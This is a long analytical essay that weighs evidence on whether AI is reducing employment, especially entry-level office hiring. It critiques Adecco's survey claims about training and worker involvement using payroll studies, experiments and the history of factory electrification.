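The researchers conclude that most of the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". This is plausible, because large layoffs should have raised unemployment, and a fall of this size could happen without layoffs. The fall is about 0.6% of white-collar jobs a year. If one office worker in ten leaves each year, employers could cause it by leaving one vacancy in 16 unfilled. The Stanford team reached the same conclusion about young workers using stronger evidence, records of individual hires and departures.

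The study's figures on entry-level jobs are less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. If the average were 20%, for example, a drop of that size would bring the share to between 18.4% and 19.4%. In other industries, the share hardly changed. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so some decline was to be expected.

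The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom may have contributed. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in the report's subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

Job losses in finance, insurance, information and business services began in late 2022, according to a February summary, Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). ChatGPT was just coming out then, so something else must have started them. These industries have kept growing with fewer workers, so they don't lack customers. AI could explain this growth with fewer workers more recently, but so could companies finding that they had hired too many people.

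Like Adecco, RAISE US has a stake in the subject, since it would have less to offer if interest rates were the main reason beginners were struggling. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it started with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

### Studies that find little or no effect

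Most studies that find no job losses look at workers of all ages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok ranked the occupations by how much people actually use Claude for the work, then tested whether trends in the highly exposed ones changed after 2023 relative to the rest. They found no detectable effect on employment.

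This doesn't contradict the Stanford study. If 7% of the people in an occupation are aged 22 to 25 and their number falls by 11%, the whole occupation shrinks by less than 1%. A comparison of yearly totals would probably miss that. The Stanford study also found little change for whole occupations. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

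Edlich and Slok did find an effect on pay, which they describe as a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so they probably mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

The Stanford researchers found no such effect on base pay. Apollo's result also depends heavily on low earners, with a decline of 24.3% for service workers and no significant effect among the highest earners. The decline for service workers is suspiciously large, and a handful of unusual occupations could be responsible, since few service occupations involve heavy use of Claude.

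Two European studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite had better information about who uses AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either by the end of 2024, and their estimates rule out average changes of more than about 2%. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European and American firms and found that AI made the European firms about 4% more productive, with no loss of jobs.

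The Danish study is the strongest evidence that AI had little effect on people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about today, because the AI agents Adecco asks about had hardly reached workplaces in 2024. The study of firms counts all employees together, so a company that replaced three juniors with three experienced people would show no change. Bagnoli's work on American and European employment separated out entry-level jobs and found declines in both regions.

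### Why steady totals can hide a loss among beginners

Like Machuel's OECD figures, the payroll studies show no general collapse in employment, but even a large loss of jobs among beginners would barely change the OECD figures.

If the Stanford result applied in full across the OECD, the employment rate would fall by about 0.35 percentage points, from 72.1% to just under 71.8%. This assumes that people aged 22 to 25 make up about 8% of the working-age population, which is true if every year of age is equally large. It also assumes that 70% of them would normally work, that 57% of those workers are in exposed jobs, that 11% of these jobs disappear, and that nobody finds other work. A slightly later retirement age would offset this fall.

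Most of them would find other work, which makes the loss even harder to see. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and one who stays at university for another year without looking for work isn't counted as unemployed.

A small change in the number of jobs can also mean a large change in the number of openings. A company with 100 employees might lose ten people a year and normally replace them all. If it hires only eight one year, its workforce shrinks by 2%, which hardly any employees will notice, but job seekers have 20% fewer openings.

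Companies can even grow while this happens. PwC found that the number of employees is rising faster at companies that use AI heavily than at those least exposed to it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the data don't show whom these companies are hiring, and that beginners may be a shrinking share.

Adecco Group (2026) is less reassuring about entry-level workers than Machuel's article. It reports that entry-level hiring has weakened sharply since 2024 in countries including the United States, Britain, India and Brazil, and cites LinkedIn data showing a 30% fall in entry-level job advertisements. The decline could have many causes, but a sharp fall is hard to reconcile with the 2.2% figure.

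If the weakness lasts, it will eventually show up in the totals, because people who miss a first job at 23 will lack experience at 30. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

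## Whether training and involving workers changes the outcome

Machuel compares groups of workers in Adecco's survey to judge how well companies introduce AI to the people they keep, since payroll records don't show this. Workers who have had AI training, or who help redesign their own jobs, give much more positive answers than other workers. He treats this as a reason for employers to offer more of both, but that follows only if training and involvement caused the more positive answers.

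### Adecco's comparisons

Machuel writes that 96% of workers involved in redesigning their roles are willing to adapt to change, compared with 29% of those left out. The share who feel at ease working with AI is 51 percentage points higher among those who have finished a course on it than among those who haven't. EconoTimes reports that 93% of AI users with training say AI makes them more productive, compared with 47% of those without. Workers who say AI is well integrated into their work are seven times less likely to feel overwhelmed by it, but that ratio doesn't show how many in either group feel overwhelmed.

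The 51-point difference is also reported without the two percentages behind it. The share of trained workers who feel comfortable can't exceed 100%, so the share of untrained workers can be at most 49%. In the Swiss results, 86% of workers who get clear information about how AI is changing their work feel comfortable with the change, according to Inside IT's *KI ist omnipräsent im Schweizer Arbeitsalltag* (2026). The article gives no figure for workers who don't get that information, so we can't tell whether informing people makes any difference.

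Adecco's announcement didn't give the size of the groups either, which matters for interpreting the 96% and the 29%. In the 2025 edition, 41% of "future-ready" workers helped redesign work around AI, compared with 24% of mainstream workers, according to UNLEASH's *One in three workers ‘future ready’ as comfort with AI-based work grows* (2025). If everyone who wasn't future-ready counted as mainstream, about 30% of all workers in that edition helped.

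If the same share of workers were involved in 2026, only 49% of the workforce would be willing to adapt. Machuel describes the workforce as "broadly open to change", which suggests more than half. For 75% to be willing, 69% would have to be involved. He would then have much less reason to complain that companies leave people out.

Adecco may have compared only the two ends of a scale, such as people who strongly agree that they are involved and people who strongly disagree. That would make the gap larger than the one between an average worker with some say and an average worker with none.

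### Who gets involved

A manager who wants help redesigning a job will probably ask an employee who already likes new software, and workers who don't want change can stay away from the workshop. In either case, the difference in willingness would exist before the redesign began. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who entered each group.

If 400 of 1,000 workers are involved, Adecco's percentages imply that 384 of them are willing to adapt, as are 174 of the other 600. That makes 558 willing workers and 442 unwilling ones. If involvement changed nobody's mind, managers must have involved 69% of the willing workers (384 of 558) and 4% of the unwilling ones (16 of 442).

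Managers' preference for willing workers seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. They would have to be 19 times as likely to pick a willing worker as an unwilling one, and most don't know their staff well enough to do that. Some redesigns also involve a whole team, including people who would rather not take part.

The 2025 figures suggest weaker selection, because future-ready workers were only 1.7 times as likely as others to be involved. If managers favoured willing workers by that much, 68% of involved workers and 47% of the others would be willing, a gap of 21 points instead of 67. The comparison is rough because being future-ready is not the same as being willing to adapt, and Adecco may count involvement when it labels workers future-ready.

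Managers' choices are one problem, and workers' opinions of their employer are another. Someone who likes their employer will tend to answer most questions about work positively, including whether they have a say in it. After the same meeting, one worker can feel consulted while a colleague feels that the boss had already decided.

Suppose half of the 1,000 workers like their employer. Of these, 70% say they are involved and 90% say they are willing to adapt. In the other half, the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each half, involvement has no connection with willingness. Across all 1,000 workers, 81% of those who say they are involved would still say they are willing to adapt, compared with 37.5% of the rest. This gap of almost 44 points would come from a general liking for the employer.

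Citing the 2025 edition, LHH reports that workers involved in redesigning their jobs trust their employer's use of AI significantly more. Involvement may well create trust, but employees who already trust their employer are more likely to volunteer and to say they were involved.

I would therefore be surprised if involvement had no effect, but the 67 points are a poor guide to its size.

The same test for training gives a less extreme result. About 67% of workers had received AI training in 2026, down from 77% a year earlier. Assuming that share also holds among AI users, selection alone would produce the gap between 93% and 47% if 80% of the people who find AI productive had completed training, compared with 21% of those who don't. That is easier to believe, because people who find AI useless have little reason to finish a course on it, and employers are more likely to train programmers,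 who have more use for AI, than receptionists.

Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* makes a similar comparison using a better sample. It reports that 48% of employees whose managers actively support their team's use of AI are engaged, compared with 30% of other employees. Gallup calls people engaged if they are involved in their work and enthusiastic about it.

| Comparison | With | Without | What selection alone would require |
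|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement and willingness to adapt (Adecco) | 96% | 29% | 69% of willing workers are involved, and 4% of unwilling ones |
| Training and feeling more productive (Adecco) | 93% | 47% | 80% of those who feel more productive have training, and 21% of the others |
| Manager support and engagement (Gallup) | 48% | 30% | 47% of engaged employees have a supportive manager, and 29% of the others |

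The last row assumes that 36% of employees have a supportive manager, the share Gallup found in organisations that use AI. Gallup's gap describes the workforce more reliably than Adecco's, but a much weaker selection effect could explain it. Managers may find it easier to support a team that is already enthusiastic.

The two things Gallup compares also overlap. Its full set of engagement questions includes whether a supervisor or someone else at work seems to care about the employee, and whether anyone encourages their development. A good manager would improve the answers and would probably also support the team's use of AI, so engagement and support for AI could occur together even if AI did nothing for engagement.

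Employees who say their manager supports AI also tend to use it more often. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that, in organisations that have adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Encouragement could easily explain this, but managers also have more occasions to support AI when their teams use it every day.

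### Comparing people with themselves

Following the same people over time can reduce selection bias. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) does this with answers from almost 34,000 American workers in Gallup's panel between 2023 and early 2026. Makridis works for Gallup, which sells advice on managing people, but is careful about what the data can prove.

Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week than similar employees elsewhere. Comparing different people, Makridis also found that a clear strategy strengthened the link between frequent AI use and engagement by 0.213 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

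When he compared each person with themselves at other times, the figure fell by about 70%, to 0.064. This comparison removes lasting differences between people, such as ambition or a cheerful temperament. The remaining effect would move an average employee past two or three of every 100 colleagues. For burnout and job satisfaction, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

If Adecco's 67-point gap shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 20 points. There is no reason to expect exactly that reduction, but the result shows how misleading comparisons between different people can be on this subject.

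Makridis also followed people who changed employers. Among them, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout, and a clear strategy offset most of the increase. This is better support for Machuel's view, because a new employer brings new leaders. But a new employer may also bring better pay or a shorter commute, and people choose their new employers. The estimates are based on fewer than 4,000 observations.

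Even surveying the same person over time can't rule out the effect of a change in mood. Someone who falls out with their boss in March may rate both the company's AI strategy and their own engagement lower in June. Makridis acknowledges that neither AI use nor the strategy was randomly assigned, and he doesn't claim to have proved cause and effect.

### Experiments with training and advice

Random assignment solves the selection problem because chance decides who gets the training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly divided 164 law students into three groups for an exam on spotting legal issues. One group had no AI, another could use a language model, and the third could use the model after about ten minutes of training.

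Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. It also raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade, compared with access alone. If training had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Students who had access without training did no better than those with no AI.

This is encouraging for Machuel, although the effect may be implausibly large. With equal groups of about 55, only eight more students used the model in the trained group than in the untrained group. Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model. But if only those eight benefited, each would have gained about 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. Training probably helped some other students too, or luck inflated the result. Chen and Bao report wide margins of error for this part of the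 analysis.

Law students in an exam also have a strong reason to use whatever helps them, but an insurance clerk who suspects that an AI course is meant to prepare for layoffs may learn the same skills and avoid using them.

Training people to use AI tools may not be enough for a company to benefit. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper with authors at the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received AI tools and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, which took part in the research. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their production around AI.

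The firms with this extra information found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other firms. Both groups had the tools and the training, so the difference came from knowing what to do with them. This is the best experimental support for Machuel's view that companies benefit from AI when they redesign work.

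The revenue gains were greatest among the top tenth of firms. Those gains raise the average, so a typical company should expect much less than a doubling. In an invented example, nine firms earn €100,000 each and the tenth earns €1 million. If the tenth firm's revenue rises to €2.71 million and the others gain nothing, average revenue is 1.9 times as high.

The experiment also didn't test whether involving employees helps. At a small startup, the founder who redesigns the work often does much of it, so there is less distance between leaders and workers than at a bank with 50,000 employees. The firms with the extra information earned more, but their demand for labour was no higher than the other firms', so redesign can evidently make a company more successful without creating jobs.

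### When a company halved its AI target

Employers can also order people to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that tried this with about 5,000 employees. The company had built an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records, but fewer than 15% of employees tried it in the first month. Management then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month and fined people who repeatedly fell short.

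Many more employees began to use the assistant, but they also learned how to meet the target. Of those who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries increased towards the end of the month. The researchers, who could read the queries, found that 31% were repeats or unrelated to work.

Three months later, headquarters lowered the target to 100 after branches reported that employees found it difficult and time-consuming. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 still enforced the old target at the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

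The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 sales employees whose results the researchers could see.

The time saved can't easily explain such a large increase. Employees sent about 26 fewer useless queries a month, and even at five minutes each that is a little over two hours, or about 1.4% of working time. The timing may matter more, since salespeople often try to close deals at the end of the month, when they were also rushing to meet the AI target. They may also have resented the rule. Or the estimate may be too high, because branches chose when to switch and those with better managers may have read the memo more carefully. Sales trends were similar across branches before the switch, which makes an overestimate less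 likely but doesn't rule it out.

The company listened to its employees, and the lower target they wanted was good for sales. But the study measures the effect of the lower target rather than the effect of listening. Sales might have risen just as much if headquarters had chosen 100 queries without asking anyone.

### Experiments with participation

In *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), Lester Coch and John French tested whether workers accept change more readily when they help plan it. They ran the study at the Harwood pyjama factory in Virginia, which paid workers by the piece. When Harwood changed workers' jobs, many became slower, complained or quit.

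Coch and French tried three ways of introducing a change. Managers explained the new method to 18 pressers, who had no say in it. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help plan their new job, while 15 examiners, in two small groups, all helped plan theirs. The pressers' output stayed low, and 17% of them quit within 40 days. Nobody quit in the other groups, and the examiners eventually produced about 14% more than before the change.

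In groups this small, 17% is three people. Coch and French also didn't assign workers at random, and the groups did different jobs, so the pressers may have faced a harder change. A second test makes the result more convincing. About ten weeks later, the 13 remaining pressers moved to another new job and all took part in planning it. This time they recovered quickly, and nobody quit.

But when French, Israel and Ås tested the same idea in a Norwegian shoe factory, they found no difference in output (*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*, 1960). The workers there had a say only over fairly minor matters, and many thought negotiating with management was the union's job. Asking workers for their views may achieve little if they can't influence anything important.

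More recently, *Having a Voice in Your Group* (Wu and Paluck, 2022) reported a randomised experiment in a Chinese textile factory. For six weeks, some work groups held a weekly 20-minute meeting in which workers discussed problems and set their own goals. These groups' productivity rose by about a tenth, and the gain lasted for weeks after the meetings ended.

These experiments make it plausible that involving workers has a real effect, though probably much smaller than the difference between 29% and 96%. But Harwood paid by the piece, so a pyjama folder who suggested a faster method could expect to earn more, while a translator who helps an employer hand translation over to AI might lose their job. Machuel's advice may work much better when companies can promise that people will keep their jobs.

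### Saved time and measured output

Another weakness in Adecco's comparison of trained and untrained AI users is that workers may overestimate the time they save. Adecco Group headed its October 2025 announcement of that year's survey with a warning that they do. Workers reported saving two hours a day, which was at odds with what many organisations were seeing. Machuel told UNLEASH that there was a "clear disconnect" between how productive employees feel and what employers measure.

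A year later, the 93% and the 47% are again shares of people who feel more productive. Training could raise that feeling without raising output, because courses usually tell workers how much time AI will save. In Switzerland, Inside IT writes of measurable productivity gains and reports that Swiss workers save 60% more time when AI is a fixed part of their workflow, compared with 20% more worldwide, but both figures come from workers' own estimates.

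Two hours is a quarter of an eight-hour day. If workers spent that time on more of the same work at the same speed, output would rise by a third. Yet People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which about nine in ten saw no measurable effect on either. Some of their firms probably measure productivity badly, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them missed an increase of a third.

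Other estimates of saved time are much lower. In a Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that the average saving was 3% of working time, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is about 14 minutes a day. The data end in 2024, so the saving is probably larger now.

Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes the latest version of the results from an experiment with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Researchers randomly gave 7,137 office workers at 66 firms access to Copilot for six months, and recorded what people did instead of asking them. In the second half of the trial, those who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week, or roughly 17% less. The researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people did.

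The Copilot users therefore saved as much time in a week as Adecco's respondents said they saved in a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two hours cover only email, while Adecco asked about AI in general. Even when workers do save time, they don't necessarily get more work done.

An earlier version of the paper, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), suggests one reason. People changed habits they could change alone, such as how they handled email, more than habits that required coordination with colleagues. An employee can answer messages faster without asking anyone, but only someone with authority over the whole team can cancel the weekly department meeting. This difference supports Machuel's case for redesigning work.

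How workers use the time AI saves them also matters. A third of workers in Adecco's 2025 survey said they spent it on the same tasks or more mundane ones. The consulting firm BCG (2026) reports that 42% of frontline employees who regularly use AI save at least a full day a week, but 66% get little or no guidance on what to do with the time. The 42% figure is also self-reported and may be too high. For managers, the 66% figure is more useful, since giving guidance takes little effort.

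Customer ratings can also be misleading. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI made customer-service agents faster and improved their ratings. But customers came back with unresolved problems about as often as before, and AI seems to have lowered the quality of service from some of the best agents.

The best-known test of whether people can judge their own time savings is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it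 had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The slowdown is not good evidence of how today's tools affect speed, because they are far more capable. People's misjudgment of that effect is more likely to have lasted, because they are still bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. An employee who would have needed 50 minutes to write a report may finish it in 40 with AI and believe that AI saved an hour rather than 10 minutes.

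METR began a larger experiment later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered both figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most, and the true gain was likely larger than METR measured.

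## The historical argument for redesigning work

The experiments with AI lasted months, but the reorganisation Machuel recommends can take years, so he also appeals to history. He writes that steam power, electricity and information technology transformed productivity only once businesses had redesigned workflows, jobs and management around them, and he expects the same of AI. Research on electricity and computers mostly supports his claim about redesign, but gives much less support to his view that workers should help redesign their work.

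### General-purpose technologies

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) lists four criteria from earlier research: plenty of room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies that make each more useful. Unlike a better loom, which helps only weavers, an electric motor can drive a loom, a lathe or a printing press, and it encourages people to invent machines that would be useless without it.

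AI easily fits this definition. But David and Wright worry that the concept is "getting out of hand", since lists of such technologies now range from the waterwheel to the laser. The group is so varied that we can predict little from a technology's membership about how quickly it will bring benefits or who will receive them.

### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he compared the slow payoffs from computers and electric power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories ran before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if few machines were running, and one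 breakdown could stop a whole room.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Initially, they replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could get its power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work didn't change.

By the late 1890s, some factories were dividing their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This "group drive" remained common until the 1920s, when many firms built new plants and put a separate motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, they could use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order they were used. Workers spent less time carrying materials back and forth, and one department could stop for repairs while the others kept running.

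Electricity supplied less than 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. According to David and Wright, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. At 5% a year, a factory gets 63% more from the same labour and capital after ten years, compared with 10% more at 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few exceptional companies can't explain the faster growth.

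The surge came more than 35 years after the first factory motors, partly because managers were slow to change. Many old plants also still worked well enough that replacing them wasn't profitable, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. The First World War and new laws then ended mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

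By the end of the 1930s, British factories had electrified about as much as American ones but gained less from it. Their productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that schooling contributed to the difference, because American employers could hire high-school graduates who quickly learned new routines. This supports Machuel's emphasis on training, although Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s.

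### What individual factories gained

National figures can't separate the effect of redesign from everything else that changed in the 1920s. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) used reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 to compare each mill with itself over time. He found that mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10% relative to those that didn't.

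Damron then looked for the cause of the gain. The mills added machines and power, but this explained little of it. They also didn't make noticeably better cloth or run more night shifts. He concludes that they must have gained by rearranging their machines. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. This evidence for redesign is good but indirect, because the reports don't describe the layout of the mills.

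The word "only" in Machuel's account is harder to defend. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, studied American urban counties from 1890 to 1940 and found rapid gains in places within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. By 1900, industries there that used a lot of power were already pulling ahead. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries had also bought more equipment and changed their mix of jobs.

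Fiszbein and colleagues still find a long delay when they compare industries without taking location into account. So the delay lasted decades nationally, but much of it was spent waiting for cheap power. Factories that could get cheap power reorganised fairly quickly, and some of the early gain may have come from lower energy costs.

Steam is a weaker example for Machuel. Damron writes that steam mainly changed how a factory generated its power, while electricity let it rearrange the work. Other historians he cites attribute most of steam's benefit to larger factories and a finer division of labour. Those were changes in organisation, but a factory could have made many of them using water power.

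### What firms gained from computers

Researchers have better firm-level records for computers than for electricity. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson, who later co-wrote the Stanford payroll study, and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the firms gained about as much from computers as from a normal investment, but over five to seven years the gain was up to five times as large.

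Brynjolfsson and Hitt took the delay as a sign that firms had also spent years on reorganisation and other changes. That is plausible, but success may also have led firms to buy computers, since a firm that does well for seven years can afford more of them.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied organisation directly and found that computers, reorganised work and skilled staff raised productivity more in combination than separately. Reorganised firms had, for example, self-managing teams and employees who decided how to do their own tasks. This is the closest the research on computers comes to supporting Machuel on involvement. But managers can impose self-managing teams, so employees who have a say in their daily work may not have helped to design their jobs.

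Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later called the delay the productivity J-curve. When a company pays its staff to redesign a process, its accounts show a cost but no new asset, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites their estimate that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed when they counted this hidden investment. The estimate is less precise than the decimal suggests, since they had to value assets that companies don't record.

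### Adecco's white paper

Adecco used the same history in *On the threshold*, its July 2026 white paper with Altermind. The company said the real risk to the world economy is "corporate inertia", meaning that companies redesign work too slowly to benefit from AI or keep people's trust. Its remedy is hybrid workforce orchestration, which in this version also covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

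The white paper expects AI to follow earlier general-purpose technologies and eventually raise both employment and real wages. It also sets out four scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to work |
|---|---|
| Flourishing Economy | AI raises productivity and creates jobs, and workers keep learning new skills |
| Capital Rules | Automation removes routine work before new opportunities restore demand for labour |
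| Walled Garden | Employment is stable, but dependence on a few AI platforms limits mobility and wage growth |
| Deus Ex Machina | Highly autonomous AI and robots replace labour at scale |

Adecco considers the last scenario the least consistent with current evidence. That is fair for 2026, but we can't infer from steady employment today what more capable AI will do in 2032.

It's also odd that Adecco sees helping organisations redesign and orchestrate work as the central opportunity in all four scenarios. If AI replaced most of a company's staff, the company would have few people left to orchestrate, and Adecco would have few to place. The problem in Capital Rules also seems to be less inertia and more that companies automate faster than displaced workers can find new jobs.

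The electricity research suggests another explanation for slow redesign. Some factories waited because the change wasn't yet profitable, and some companies may be waiting for the same reason now. An insurer that expects much better AI agents next year could sensibly postpone rebuilding its claims department around this year's, and an outsider couldn't tell that delay from inertia.

Adecco gives two figures for the share of American firms with AI in their core workflows: 18% and fewer than one in ten. The 18% is probably wrong. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used Census Bureau data and found that about 18% of firms used AI at all, which includes a bakery that asks a chatbot to write its advertisements. The lower figure is more believable for deep integration.

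### Redesign without the workers' help

Even if companies need to redesign work, their employees don't necessarily have to take part in the redesign. The factories of the 1920s are mostly evidence that they don't, since engineers and owners planned the new layouts and productivity still rose.

Ford's moving assembly line is the best-known case. Workers disliked it, and many left. Raff and Summers, in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), give a turnover rate of 370% for 1913, so Ford had to fill the average job nearly four times. In January 1914 the company roughly doubled pay to five dollars a day, and turnover fell to 54% that year. Ford needed workers to accept the line, and it persuaded them by raising their pay rather than by giving them a say in the line's design.

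North Carolina's mill owners also gained without sharing much with their lowest-paid workers. Damron found that electrification raised the top daily wage by about 4.5% for men and 3.5% for women, but left the lowest wages unchanged. Textile workers in the 1920s complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers made each person look after more machines. Electrified mills did have more spindles per worker, though this may be partly because workers spent less time moving materials.

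In other industries, workers' share of output was about 4% lower in electrified factories than in others. The difference was no longer significant when Damron followed the same plants over time. Fiszbein and colleagues also found that labour's share fell, at least early on. Employment grew along with productivity in places and industries where firms were small, but not where they were large. They suggest that large firms raised their profit margins instead of cutting prices and selling more. The benefit to workers may therefore depend on competition as much as on leadership.

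Machuel could reply that offices differ from factories. An engineer can see where the looms stand, but may not know that a claims clerk always phones one particular hospital because its forms are unreliable, so leaving the clerk out of the redesign could be expensive. This is a good argument, and the experiments on worker participation lend it some support, but it is based on office work today rather than the history of electricity.

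### Whether AI will follow the pattern

In *AI will not trigger employment collapse, staffing company Adecco Group says*, Revill quotes Machuel as saying there is "no evidence we will have a different scenario with AI". David and Wright were more careful about computers in 1999. They thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that productivity had to surge or that computers would spread at the same pace as electricity had.

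AI could break the pattern because it may be able to do both the old tasks and the new ones. An electric motor could turn a loom but couldn't inspect the cloth, so people still had work in the redesigned mill. Adecco expects new work in orchestration, oversight and integration, but AI might take over some of that too. A company might have an AI agent process its invoices and a clerk check them, then give the checking to another agent a year later. AI can also help plan the redesign, which may make the delay shorter than it was with earlier technologies.

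AI is spreading faster than electricity did by at least one measure. In Damron's data, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, or 3.7 percentage points a year. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census Bureau's survey, shows that the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 8 points a year. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey that the share had reached about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.

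The comparison favors AI, because a mill counted only after it had bought and installed equipment, while a business counts if it has used AI in the past two weeks. The best reply to the objection is also based on this difference. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes most current use as help with single tasks inside existing workflows, where delays elsewhere limit the gain. A lawyer who drafts a contract in ten minutes instead of two hours may still wait a week for the client's signature. People will also keep some work as long as AI can't do every step, and companies may need more workers if cheaper products bring in more customers.

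Most evidence on integration supports this reply for now. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks. Roughly 117,000 businesses answered the survey, only about one in ten of those asked. Large companies have gone further. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) classes 21% of these large American companies as having integrated AI deeply in 2025.

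The profits of those companies follow the J-curve. Early adopters were 1% to 3% less profitable than companies without AI, while those with deep integration were around 6% more profitable. So far, this is weak evidence that redesign raises profits, because profitable companies can more easily afford a long reorganisation, and the same study's productivity estimates show no gain for the most deeply integrated firms.

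Executives expect AI to have modest effects over the next three years. Those surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs in a company of 1,000. Their forecasts may be unreliable, because although 69% of the firms use AI, the executives themselves use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. They also answered by early 2026, before the latest AI agents were released.

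Shallow use may also explain why job losses have been small. Bonney and colleagues found AI-related job cuts at only 2% of firms, but the cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in putting it to work. After accounting for these factors, they found no significant link between cuts and how much employees used AI for their own tasks. These are correlations, and a company that already plans to shrink may invest in AI for that reason. But the firms where cuts were more common are also the ones that have gone furthest in doing what Machuel recommends.
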